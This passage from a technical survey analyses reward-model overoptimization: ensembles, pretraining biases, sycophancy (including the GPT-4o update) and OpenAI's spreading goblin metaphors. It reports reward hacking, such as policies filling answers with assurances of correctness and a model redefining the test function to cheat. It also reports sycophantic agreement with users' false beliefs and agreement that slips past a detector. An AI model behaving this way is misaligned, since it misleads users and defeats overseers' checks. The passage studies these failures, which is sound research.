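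The ensembles' results followed the same order. Eisenstein and colleagues used each reward model or ensemble to pick the best of 64 summaries, then compared it with an ordinary summary from the base policy, using a larger T5 reward model as the judge. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble of five fine-tuning seeds, and 90.0% with an ensemble of five pretraining seeds. Both ensembles used the mean of their members' scores. With the worst-case rule, the pretraining ensemble's win rate was slightly lower, at 88.3%.

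Ensembles made a larger difference in reinforcement learning. The table gives the larger reward model's average score for policies trained to reply helpfully. Training used the smallest reward models, and the ensembles took the mean of their members' scores.

| KL penalty | Single reward model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
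| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With the weakest penalty, the policy trained on a single reward model lost far more than the one trained on the pretraining ensemble. But the pretraining ensemble's policy still did worse at a penalty of 0.025 than at 0.05, so the ensemble delayed overoptimization without preventing it. Larger pretraining ensembles showed no such decline in the judge's scores. However, the judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, and evaluation by a separate language model that wasn't trained on them showed more overoptimization. The judge probably missed some of the reward models' errors because it shared them.

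### Habits that every member rewards

The clearest evidence of compounding is how often the policies produced lists. In the data for the conversation task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained a list, so a reward model that had learned only from how often lists won would neither reward nor penalize them. After training against the pretraining ensemble, about 50% of the policy's answers contained a list. Eisenstein and colleagues found a similar rise in policies trained individually against three of the ensemble's five members.

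Summaries of Reddit posts grew in the same way. People slightly preferred summaries that were longer and copied more from the post, but training against the ensemble doubled both the length of the summaries and the length of their longest copied passage. In the factuality task, policies trained against each member began writing very short summaries with few numbers in them. Such summaries have few chances to be wrong, so ensembles helped only slightly.

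Strong optimization of a very small preference could account for the lists. The policy in that experiment had a KL penalty of 0.05. If its base policy also used lists 8% of the time, raising that to 50% means multiplying the odds of a list by 11.5. By the formula for the best possible policy, a list would have to add only $0.05 \times \log 11.5 = 0.12$ points to an answer's score. Labelers with that preference would choose the version with a list 53% of the time, and lists would appear in about 8.5% of preferred answers and 7.5% of rejected ones, a difference that is easy to miss in the data.

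This calculation assumes that training reached the optimum. Eisenstein and colleagues also didn't measure how much the reward models relied on lists with the rest of the answer held fixed, so lists may have spread partly because they came with other features the reward models rewarded. Either way, the policy shifted toward lists much more than the preference data would suggest, and averaging five reward models didn't prevent it.

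The members didn't disagree enough about these answers to reveal a problem. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close decisions but underestimate it for examples far from the training data. A policy can start producing such examples, and all the members may extend the same trend to them.

For instance, five reward models might all have learned to add about 0.010 points per extra word, with a standard deviation of 0.001 between models. For an answer 400 words longer than usual, the average bonus is 4 points and the standard deviation among members is only 0.4. Uncertainty-weighted scoring with $c = 0.5$ would subtract just 0.08 points. The total bonus for $s$ extra words is then $0.010s - 0.5(0.001s)^2$, which keeps growing until the answer is 10,000 words longer than usual. Worst-case scoring sets no limit, since even the model with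 the smallest bonus rewards every extra word. The members disagree more as answers get longer, but far too little to offset the bonus they share.

### Why more members don't help

A theorem from 2026 shows what happens as an ensemble grows. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, suppose that a developer draws reward models at random from everything a given training procedure could produce, then averages their scores. Let $R_n$ be the average of $n$ such models, $\bar r$ the average over all the models the procedure could produce, and $r^*$ the gold reward. If the rewards are bounded, the best possible policies satisfy

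$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi(R_n)}[r^*] \;\longrightarrow\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi(\bar r)}[r^*]$$

at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$. When $\bar r$ equals the gold reward, the policy becomes as good as one trained on the gold reward itself. When every run of the procedure tends to give lists an extra 0.12 points, so does $\bar r$, and a larger ensemble only approaches the policy for that biased reward more reliably.

The theorem doesn't establish how many members are enough. The constant in its rate can be as large as $e^{2m/\lambda}/\lambda$, where $m$ is the largest possible size of a reward. With rewards between −2 and 2 and a penalty of 0.05, the exponent is 80, so the guarantee is too weak to be useful for any ensemble that someone could train. The theorem is useful for showing where the policy ends up, which depends on the training procedure the members share. Using different fine-tuning seeds averages out only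 the random effects of fine-tuning. Using different pretraining seeds also averages out those of pretraining, but Eisenstein and colleagues drew all their pretraining text from the same collection, so their members could still share anything they learned from it.

One ensemble of models from different developers also failed, although such models should have less in common. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on grade-school math problems without showing it the correct answers. An evaluator model read each solution and answered "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". When the Qwen model evaluated its own solutions, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed with further training while the reward kept rising. The solutions had filled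 with empty assurances that the answer must be correct, and some repeated the final answer over and over.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the Qwen model itself and frozen Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training, after the policy found phrases that most of the evaluators accepted. This happened even though averaging log probabilities is fairly cautious. If one evaluator gives "Yes" a probability of 0.001, its log probability is −6.9, which pulls the average down sharply however sure the others are.

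The four evaluators weren't reward models trained on human comparisons, so bias in shared preference labels can't explain the failure. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the policy exploited a general tendency to agree. Language models might all acquire this tendency from similar pretraining text, although the experiment doesn't test where it came from.

Including the correct answer in a few evaluation prompts worked much better than adding evaluators. In another run, the model evaluated its own solutions, and the researchers included the correct answer in 1% of the evaluation prompts. Accuracy declined only slightly, and with 10% it stayed stable. This may be because assurances in the solutions eventually lead the model to answer a confident "Yes" for almost all of them, so their rewards differ little. The few prompts with a known answer would then have an unusually large influence, because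 wrong solutions still lose a lot of reward there.

### Biases inherited from pretraining

Reward models start as language models, so they can have preferences that did not come from their comparison data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for such preferences in ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the vocabulary as a reply. Across 27 positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love", lower. In one pair from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the Gemma-based model's top answers were variations of "Love"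 and the Llama-based model's were variations of "Freedom".

The language models had the same leanings before they became reward models. Christian and colleagues found the difference in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma gave to these words, in both their pretrained and chat versions. They also calculated which reward would turn a Gemma chat model into a Llama one, using the relation between rewards and log probabilities that DPO relies on. In all 21 pairs they compared, using models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, this reward was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love".

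To see whether preference data would remove the difference, the researchers trained Llama and Gemma reward models with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. In a separate series, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mostly close the gap between Llama and Gemma, and reward models built on Qwen still differed from both. Another team's pair of reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their training method is designed to preserve the original language model's abilities.

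These tests mainly covered one-word answers, and Christian and colleagues didn't train policies on the reward models. But the results suggest that a developer who builds five reward models on Llama will get five that lean toward "Freedom". Replacing some of them with Gemma-based models would partly cancel that bias, but a tendency that Llama and Gemma share would remain.

A policy and a reward model can also share a shortcut through inherited biases. Suppose that a policy built on Llama answers "Freedom" 30% of the time, and that a reward model built on Llama scores that answer 0.1 points above the alternatives. With a KL penalty of 0.05, the best possible policy answers "Freedom" 76% of the time. If the reward model came from another family and scored "Freedom" 0.1 points below the alternatives, the rate would fall to 5.5%. On this reasoning, a common ancestor makes compounding more likely,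 because the reward model gives higher scores to answers that the base policy already tends to produce.

### When the reward model and the policy have different ancestors

The available evidence favors choosing a reward model related to the policy over an unrelated one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used each of 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and other skills. The table leaves out three reward models that scored poorly on the benchmark and gives ranges for the other 14.

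| Reward model built on | Preference data | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 score | Score after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu (9 models) | Tulu's, or Tulu's and Skywork's | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu (2 models) | Skywork's only | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct (3 models) | Tulu's, or Tulu's and Skywork's | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

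The best-of-16 scores come from a different set of tests, so they are comparable with each other but not with the scores after reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning prompts came from Tulu's preference data, so the two reward models trained only on Skywork's data count as mismatched.

The reward models built on Llama Instruct were the most accurate on the benchmark and the best at choosing among sixteen of the policy's own answers. But policies trained on them barely improved, and one gained only 0.4 points. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues retrained with a weaker KL penalty. These reward models could evidently rank the policy's initial answers, so the problem must have arisen as training changed the policy.

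Malik and colleagues don't establish what went wrong. In a separate test with answers from eight language models, they found that reward models slightly favor text from their own base model. A policy trained on a Llama-based reward model might therefore have gained reward by sounding more like Llama, without getting more answers right. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the scores after training don't show whether the policies picked up a shortcut or failed to learn much.

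The finding is compatible with the value of diversity among reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues varied how the members of an ensemble were related to each other, while Malik and colleagues used one reward model at a time and varied how it was related to the policy. In the Eisenstein summarization experiment, the policy was a public T5 model that hadn't come from any of the five pretraining runs, so every reward model was equally unrelated to it. Members of an ensemble can make different mistakes while each still scores the policy's answers reasonably well.

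In *RewardBench 2*, Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct started from the same pretrained Llama model and differed only in their later fine-tuning, so different pretraining can't explain the damage. The mixed pairs in the previous section's Qwen and Llama experiments did differ in pretraining, and they had about as much unbacked proxy gain as matched pairs.

A developer who wants both advantages could build reward models on several pretrained models and train each on comparisons between the policy's own answers to the prompts planned for reinforcement learning. This might not be enough, because one of the Llama-based reward models was trained only on Tulu's preference data, which included the policy's own answers, and the policy trained with that reward model still reached only 56.4.

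## Agreement with users' mistaken beliefs

Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief, although researchers also use the word for flattery. For example, a user might ask whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and add that they think it can. The correct answer is no, but an assistant might say yes because the user seems to expect it. Sycophancy is harder to measure than length because a program can't just count it, and agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong.

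### What labelers prefer

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) analyzed 15,000 of Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful answers to find out whether labelers reward agreement. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, but truthfulness also helped an answer win. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. A 56% chance of winning corresponds to a difference of 0.24 in Bradley-Terry scores, so these labelers had at most a mild preference for agreement.

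Labelers may also fail to notice that an answer that agrees with the user is wrong. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and used them to test the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. It scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also chose the explained corrections less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was deliberately hard, since each persuasive answer was the one another reward model scored highest out of 4,096. Ordinary sycophantic answers would probably outscore corrections less often.

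### The mixed-pair statistic

Shapira and colleagues work out when such preferences make a reward model favor agreement. They look at mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Let $y_1$ be a random agreeing answer from the base policy, $y_0$ a random correcting answer, and $P(y_1 \succ y_0)$ the probability that a labeler picks the agreeing one. Their statistic is the average log-odds in favor of agreement:

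$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right].$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that a labeler prefers one answer to another equal the first answer's score minus the second's. If the labelers' choices fit that model and the reward model has learned them perfectly, $B(x)$ is the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting ones. When $B(x)$ is positive, the covariance rule implies that weak optimization makes agreement more common, though a few very high scores can reverse the effect under strong optimization.

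A reward model can score agreement lower on average even when labelers prefer it in most pairs, because averaging log-odds gives a lopsided loss far more weight than a narrow win. Suppose that 90% of the agreeing answers are plausible and each beats any correcting answer 60% of the time. The other 10% are absurd and win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of the votes. But the log-odds are +0.41 for the plausible answers and −4.60 for the absurd ones, so $B = 0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 4.60 = -0.09$.

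Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen no matter how often agreement wins, but it is implausible when the preference for agreement is strong. For it to happen when agreement wins 90% of the votes in a two-group example like this one, labelers would have to reject the absurd answers by odds of about $10^{19}$ to 1. The exception matters mainly when the preference is mild, as it seems to be in Anthropic's data.

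The sign of $B$ can also mislead when labelers' choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. In one example with four possible answers, $B$ is 0.32 but the reward gap is −0.07. Shapira and colleagues show that the gap is at least

$$B(x) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's average error in predicting win rates on mixed pairs, and all the true and predicted win rates lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. With $\delta = 0.1$ and an average error of two percentage points, $B$ must exceed 0.22 to guarantee a positive gap. A uniform 56% preference for agreement, which gives 0.24, would barely be enough.

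They also conjecture that $B$ is larger when the person who wrote the prompt labels the answers, because that person may hold the misconception. Nobody has tested this yet.

### One reward model, two outcomes

Shapira and colleagues measured how often three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, favor agreement with the user. They used factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the assistant's earlier one. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to correct any mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

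These figures are rough. The instructions for agreeing answers prohibited any hint that the user might be wrong, so those answers may have sounded more confident. That could have affected their scores, because Fein and colleagues found that reward models penalize hedging. Some prompts also contained no mistaken belief. In one template, the user suggests the correct answer, and one question asks for the assistant's favorite color.

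The researchers then divided the prompts by whether the reward model gave agreement the higher average score, and applied best-of-n to answers from a different language model. As n increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others, even though the reward model and procedure were the same.

An average over all prompts can hide both effects. If best-of-n raised sycophancy by 20 percentage points on 35% of prompts and lowered it by 10 points on the rest, the overall rate would rise by only half a point. A developer who saw only that number might conclude that the reward model was harmless.

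The experiment tests the direction of the change but not its size, so it can't show whether the bias compounds or is only passed on. Shapira and colleagues also report that a policy trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the fine-tuned model it started from. That policy was a public checkpoint, and its training may have used a different reward model from the one in the best-of-n test.

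### How sure the base policy is

The covariance rule multiplies the reward gap by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the base policy's rate of agreement. A policy that almost always says, correctly, that muscle can't turn into fat produces few agreeing answers for the reward model to reinforce.

Under strong optimization, even a policy that rarely agrees with users' mistaken beliefs can learn to do so often. If agreement adds 0.24 points to any answer's reward and the KL penalty coefficient is 0.05, a policy that starts out agreeing 1% of the time will agree 55% of the time at the optimum.

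The rate that matters is the policy's rate once the prompt includes the user's opinion. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's initial certainty from the effect of that opinion. It measures how far the model's own answer leads the user's suggestion in log-probability, and how much the suggestion reduces that lead. If a suggestion cuts the lead from 3 to 2, the model's top answer stays the same. But with only two options, the probability of the wrong answer rises from 5% to 12%, which more than doubles $p(1-p)$.

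The study covered 13 open checkpoints with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from pretrained models to finished assistants. Every pretrained model already shifted toward a claim in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. Post-training made the preferred answer's lead over other answers 2 to 20 times larger, so an assistant can change its answer less often than its pretrained version even if the user's opinion shifts it just as much.

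Certainty did much less to keep models from changing their answers in conversation. When the user wrote "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong option before the model had answered, post-trained models, including finished assistants, switched on 12% to 52% of the questions they had got right. When the same sentence came after the model's answer, they switched on 61% to 100%. The OLMo 2 models gave up even their surest answers every time. A model can therefore answer a question correctly on its own and still often agree with a user who gets it wrong, and training can amplify that tendency.

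This tendency to give in appeared during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Later preference training reduced it in the Tülu 3 models and increased it in OLMo 2. Yao and colleagues looked only at the letter of a multiple-choice answer, so models that reason at length before replying might behave differently.

### Mixed results from optimization

The first detailed experiments on optimization, from 2023, gave mixed results. Sharma and colleagues measured three kinds of sycophancy: praising an argument more when the user likes it, changing a factual answer to match the user's guess, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. They drew up to 32 answers per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 and chose among them with the Claude 2 reward model. Choosing from more answers increased the first kind, biased feedback, but reduced the other two.

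Reinforcement learning against the same reward model made the policy give biased feedback and repeat users' mistakes about poems more often. The policy was already sycophantic before this training, so pretraining or fine-tuning must have contributed. Sharma and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning should have removed the sycophancy if the reward model strongly discouraged it.

The researchers also made a less sycophantic version of the reward model by starting each conversation it scored with a request for truthful answers. Best-of-n gave consistently less sycophantic answers with this version than with the original. The original could therefore reduce some kinds of sycophancy and still favor agreement in cases where a better reward model would not.

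In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) held the policy fixed and changed the reward model. The policy commented on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. Best-of-n sampling with UltraRM (13 billion parameters) made the comments follow the user's opinion more closely, while Starling-RM (7 billion) made them follow it less closely. Starling-RM was trained only on AI-generated preferences, which may explain the difference, though Papadatos and Freedman also suggest that it was too small to learn the bias.

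Nevertheless, a version of the same policy that its developers had trained against Starling-RM was slightly more sycophantic than the original. As with the mistakes about poems, sycophancy fell under best-of-n but was higher after reinforcement learning with the same reward model. Habits learned on other prompts might have carried over, or reinforcement learning might have found high-scoring answers that a small sample missed. The evidence that the two methods really have opposite effects is weak, because the Starling difference was small and came from only 100 poems, and the Claude experiments used different starting policies for the two methods.

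### More agreement from data that doesn't favor it

A policy can also become more sycophantic when its preference data on balance disfavor agreement. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They asked it 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterward.

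The DPO data contained about 260,000 comparisons, and agreement was slightly less common in the chosen answers (5.9%) than in the rejected ones (6.4%). When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time. Based on these pairs, training should have made the policy less sycophantic.

Blank and colleagues traced most of the increase to the models that wrote the answers. In nearly half of the comparisons, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often. Training only on these pairs raised the policy's rate to 35%, while swapping the chosen and rejected answers lowered it to 0.6%. Across 15 policies trained with different pairs of writers, the log ratio of the writers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the policy's rate.

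The policy apparently learned to resemble the larger writer in general, including in how it responds to challenges. Only 4% of the comparisons contained more than one turn, and only 11 comparisons involved a user correcting a fact. Removing the 60,000 comparisons that an attribution method linked most closely to sycophancy didn't reduce it.

This result shows that checking the data for agreement isn't enough, because a policy can extend what it learned on ordinary questions to situations the data hardly cover. It doesn't contradict the mixed-pair theorem, which assumes unlimited comparisons for the prompt in question. Because DPO has no separate reward model, the experiment can't show whether a reward model would have learned the same tendency, or whether training a policy on its scores would have strengthened that tendency.

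### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains these models with several reward signals at once. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post published around the time of the withdrawal, also attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

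A small change in the weights on the reward signals could plausibly have had a large effect. Suppose the main signal scores agreement 0.3 points lower than correction, and users' ratings score it 0.5 points higher. Agreement then earns 0.1 points less than correction overall if ratings make up a quarter of the total reward, and 0.1 points more if they make up half. With a base rate of 10% for agreement and a penalty coefficient of 0.05, the best possible policy agrees 1.5% of the time in the first case and 45% in the second.

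OpenAI's tests didn't catch the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. The trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that the update had added to training, so it could easily have shared their bias. These ratings also come from the people who wrote the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect the preference for agreement to be strongest in that situation.

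The incident is good evidence that changes in training can make a deployed model much more sycophantic within one update, but much weaker evidence about how the two stages combine. OpenAI changed the user feedback, memory and training data together, and called its explanation an early assessment. It didn't publish how much each reward signal favored agreement, how often the model agreed before this training, or the results of removing one change at a time. The policy might have amplified a slight bias in the reward or just reproduced a large one.

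### A penalty on agreement

One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops optimization from increasing agreement. As with compliments, optimization of strength $\beta$ multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$, the ratio of the average weights $e^{\beta r}$ of agreeing and correcting answers. Subtracting $\alpha$ points from every agreeing answer multiplies them by $e^{-\beta\alpha}$. The two effects offset each other when

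$$\alpha = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

The maximum makes the penalty zero on prompts where optimization would already reduce agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that the optimal policy under this penalty has the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary RLHF optimum among all policies that agree no more often than the base policy. It keeps the same relative probabilities as ordinary RLHF within the agreeing answers and within the correcting ones.

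If agreement adds exactly 0.3 points to every answer, the penalty is 0.3 at any $\beta$. If the scores vary, the penalty also depends on their spread. For normally distributed scores with variance $\sigma_1^2$ for agreeing answers and $\sigma_0^2$ for correcting ones, the formula gives a penalty equal to the average gap plus $\beta(\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_0^2)/2$. With a gap of 0.3, variances of 0.10 and 0.04, and $\beta = 10$, the penalty doubles to 0.6 because agreeing answers are more common among the highest-scoring ones.

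Developers can't calculate a separate penalty for every prompt, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty for all prompts that contain false beliefs. It would keep agreement from rising on average, but would be too large for some prompts and too small for others. It also wouldn't remove any sycophancy already in the base policy.

Shapira and colleagues didn't test their formula, but Papadatos and Freedman had already tried a similar penalty. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a reward model's internal activations, on about 400 examples of sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers. They included examples in which the user was right, because training the probe only on questions of opinion would have taught it to penalize all agreement, even with a user who says that the Earth is round. When they subtracted the probe's score from UltraRM's reward, best-of-n sampling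 reduced biased feedback on poems instead of increasing it. Papadatos and Freedman didn't measure whether the feedback stayed equally useful.

The detector is the weak point, because the policy can learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Suppose agreement adds 0.3 points, the penalty subtracts 0.3 from each answer the detector flags, and the base policy agrees 10% of the time. The detector catches 19 out of 20 agreeing answers but misses those that support the user's belief through selective emphasis. At $\beta = 20$, the missed answers grow from 0.5% to 67% of the policy's output. The share of answers the detector flags falls from 9.5% to 3%, so the penalty appears to work, but actual agreement rises from 10% to 70%.

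Papadatos and Freedman acknowledge that probes can be brittle, and their experiment optimized only weakly against this one. Best-of-32 can make an answer at most 32 times as likely, while the missed answers in the example become 134 times as likely.

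## OpenAI's goblin metaphors and repeated rounds of training

A year after the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI investigated why its models kept using goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors. This habit was less harmful than the sycophancy, but OpenAI published more about its cause. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first measured the habit in November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1, and found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

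The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, especially among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's several personality styles. Choosing it added a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) to act as a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so goblins came up about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it.

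### The reward for playfulness

The system prompt's instruction to use playful language explains part of this. But OpenAI had also trained the model with a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style. To check it, the company compared answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The Nerdy reward tended to be higher for answers with those words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Creature words seem to have served as a shortcut for playfulness in the reward.

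The covariance rule depends on comparisons like this one, between answers to the same prompt. But answers with goblins may have been more playful in other ways too, and OpenAI doesn't report scores for pairs of answers that differ only in the creature word. It also doesn't give the size of the bonus or say whether the signal came from a reward model trained on human comparisons.

PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports, from OpenAI's chart, that goblin mentions with the Nerdy personality were 3,881% higher in GPT-5.4 than in GPT-5.2, a 40-fold increase. A small bonus could have produced this increase, as with the lists in the experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues. By the same calculation, with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.05, a goblin would have to add only $0.05 \times \log 40 = 0.18$ points to an answer's score. Labelers with that preference would choose the goblin version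 55% of the time. OpenAI hasn't published its penalty coefficient, and the two models differed in other ways, so the calculation only makes compounding plausible.

### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, so the covariance rule predicts no change under other prompts. But the company tracked goblin mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same relative proportion with and without the prompt. The policy's own shortcut was to use creature words everywhere instead of only where they earned a reward. This is one of the three forms of policy bias, the spread of a habit from one prompt to another.

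The same relative increase can correspond to very different absolute increases. If mentions rose from 1% to 10% of answers with the Nerdy prompt and from 0.01% to 0.1% without it, both rates grew tenfold, but the first rose by 9 percentage points and the second by 0.09.

The habit seems to have spread less in ChatGPT itself than in OpenAI's training samples. PC Gamer reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin mentions rose by 737% with the Quirky personality, 265% with Friendly and 64% with the default one, but fell with Efficient and Professional. The 64% increase is much smaller than the 40-fold increase under Nerdy, and OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. Its training samples may have used different prompts from those of ordinary users. The order of the personalities suggests that the habit spread mostly to styles similar to Nerdy, although Quirky could also have had a reward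 that favored goblins.

Such a rare habit is also easy to miss. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post from just before OpenAI's explanation, reports a test that asked five GPT models ten times each what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. Without a system prompt, only 2 of the 50 answers mentioned goblins, and neither came from GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. The post treated this and similar tests as evidence against a cause in RLHF. But a model that mentions goblins in 1% of its answers has about a 90% chance of not mentioning them in any of ten answers.

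In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the spread under controlled conditions. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on answers that always contained the word "goblin", with the same system prompt in every example, and then measured how often the models used the word under other prompts. After training with "You are a helpful assistant", Llama used it in 60% of its answers under that prompt and 51% under others. After training with a prompt for a playful mentor, which resembles the Nerdy personality, the habit spread much less, and the goblin rate was 62 percentage points higher under the training prompt than under the others.

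The researchers repeated this with 15 training prompts and four habits, including sycophancy and cheating on programming tests. A habit stayed more local when the training prompt moved the model's internal activations further from their state without a system prompt. This correlation averaged 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

On this evidence, goblin metaphors learned under a distinctive personality like Nerdy should have mostly stayed there, and in ChatGPT they largely did. Earlier training can weaken that separation, though. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to respond to web text the same way with the playful-mentor prompt as without any prompt, then taught it a new habit under the playful-mentor prompt. The gap between the training prompt and other prompts fell from 26 to 6 points for sycophancy and from 18.5 to about zero for cheating, but only from 62 to 51 for goblins. A commercial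 model goes through many stages of training, so its habits might spread more widely than those of a model trained once, but we can't check this from OpenAI's account.

Those models learned by copying examples, whereas OpenAI's model learned its goblin metaphors from a reward. Zhao and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning, on programming problems where Qwen could earn full marks by redefining the function that ran the tests. After training under a single prompt, Qwen cheated in 50% of its answers under that prompt and about as often, in 54%, under a prompt that explicitly prohibited cheating.

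The same experiments suggest that developers could limit the spread of a habit without first identifying it. The researchers trained the model under a chosen system prompt and added a penalty for changes in its answers without one. In the programming task, cheating fell to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model kept most of its gain in accuracy. The penalty also cut Llama's use of goblins under other prompts from 51% to 6%, while the rate under the training prompt was 64%.

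### Reusing the model's own answers

Goblin metaphors could also pass from one model to the next without any reward. OpenAI uses some of its models' answers as fine-tuning examples for later models, which learn to copy whatever the answers contain. In GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses are excluded.

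Reuse can compound a slight bias in the reward. Suppose that a goblin adds 0.05 points to an answer's score and the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ is also 0.05. The best possible policy then multiplies the odds of a goblin by $e$, which raises a base rate of 0.1% to 0.27%. If developers fine-tune the next base policy to copy these answers and then train it on the same reward, the odds grow by a factor of $e$ again. The rate is 0.73% after two rounds, 2% after three and 5% after four. In general, $k$ such rounds give

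$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{k\,r(x,y)/\lambda},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the first base policy. This is the same as a single round with the penalty coefficient divided by $k$. Each round's penalty looks no larger than before, because it measures the distance only from the latest base policy.

Perfect copying without the reward would keep the rate at 0.27%, so reuse alone would pass the bias on without strengthening it. Something else must have contributed to the increase in GPT-5.5. OpenAI may have chosen playful answers for the fine-tuning data more often than plain ones, or the Nerdy reward may still have been in use. OpenAI started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause of the goblins, and it doesn't say whether that training included the reward. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but its training could still have included the reward.

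OpenAI also gives no absolute rates. A 175% increase could mean that goblins went from appearing in one answer in a million to almost three, or from one in a hundred to almost three. The company does not estimate how much of the increase came from the reward, the spread to other prompts, or the reuse of answers. To find out, it would have to train separate models, each with one of these removed.

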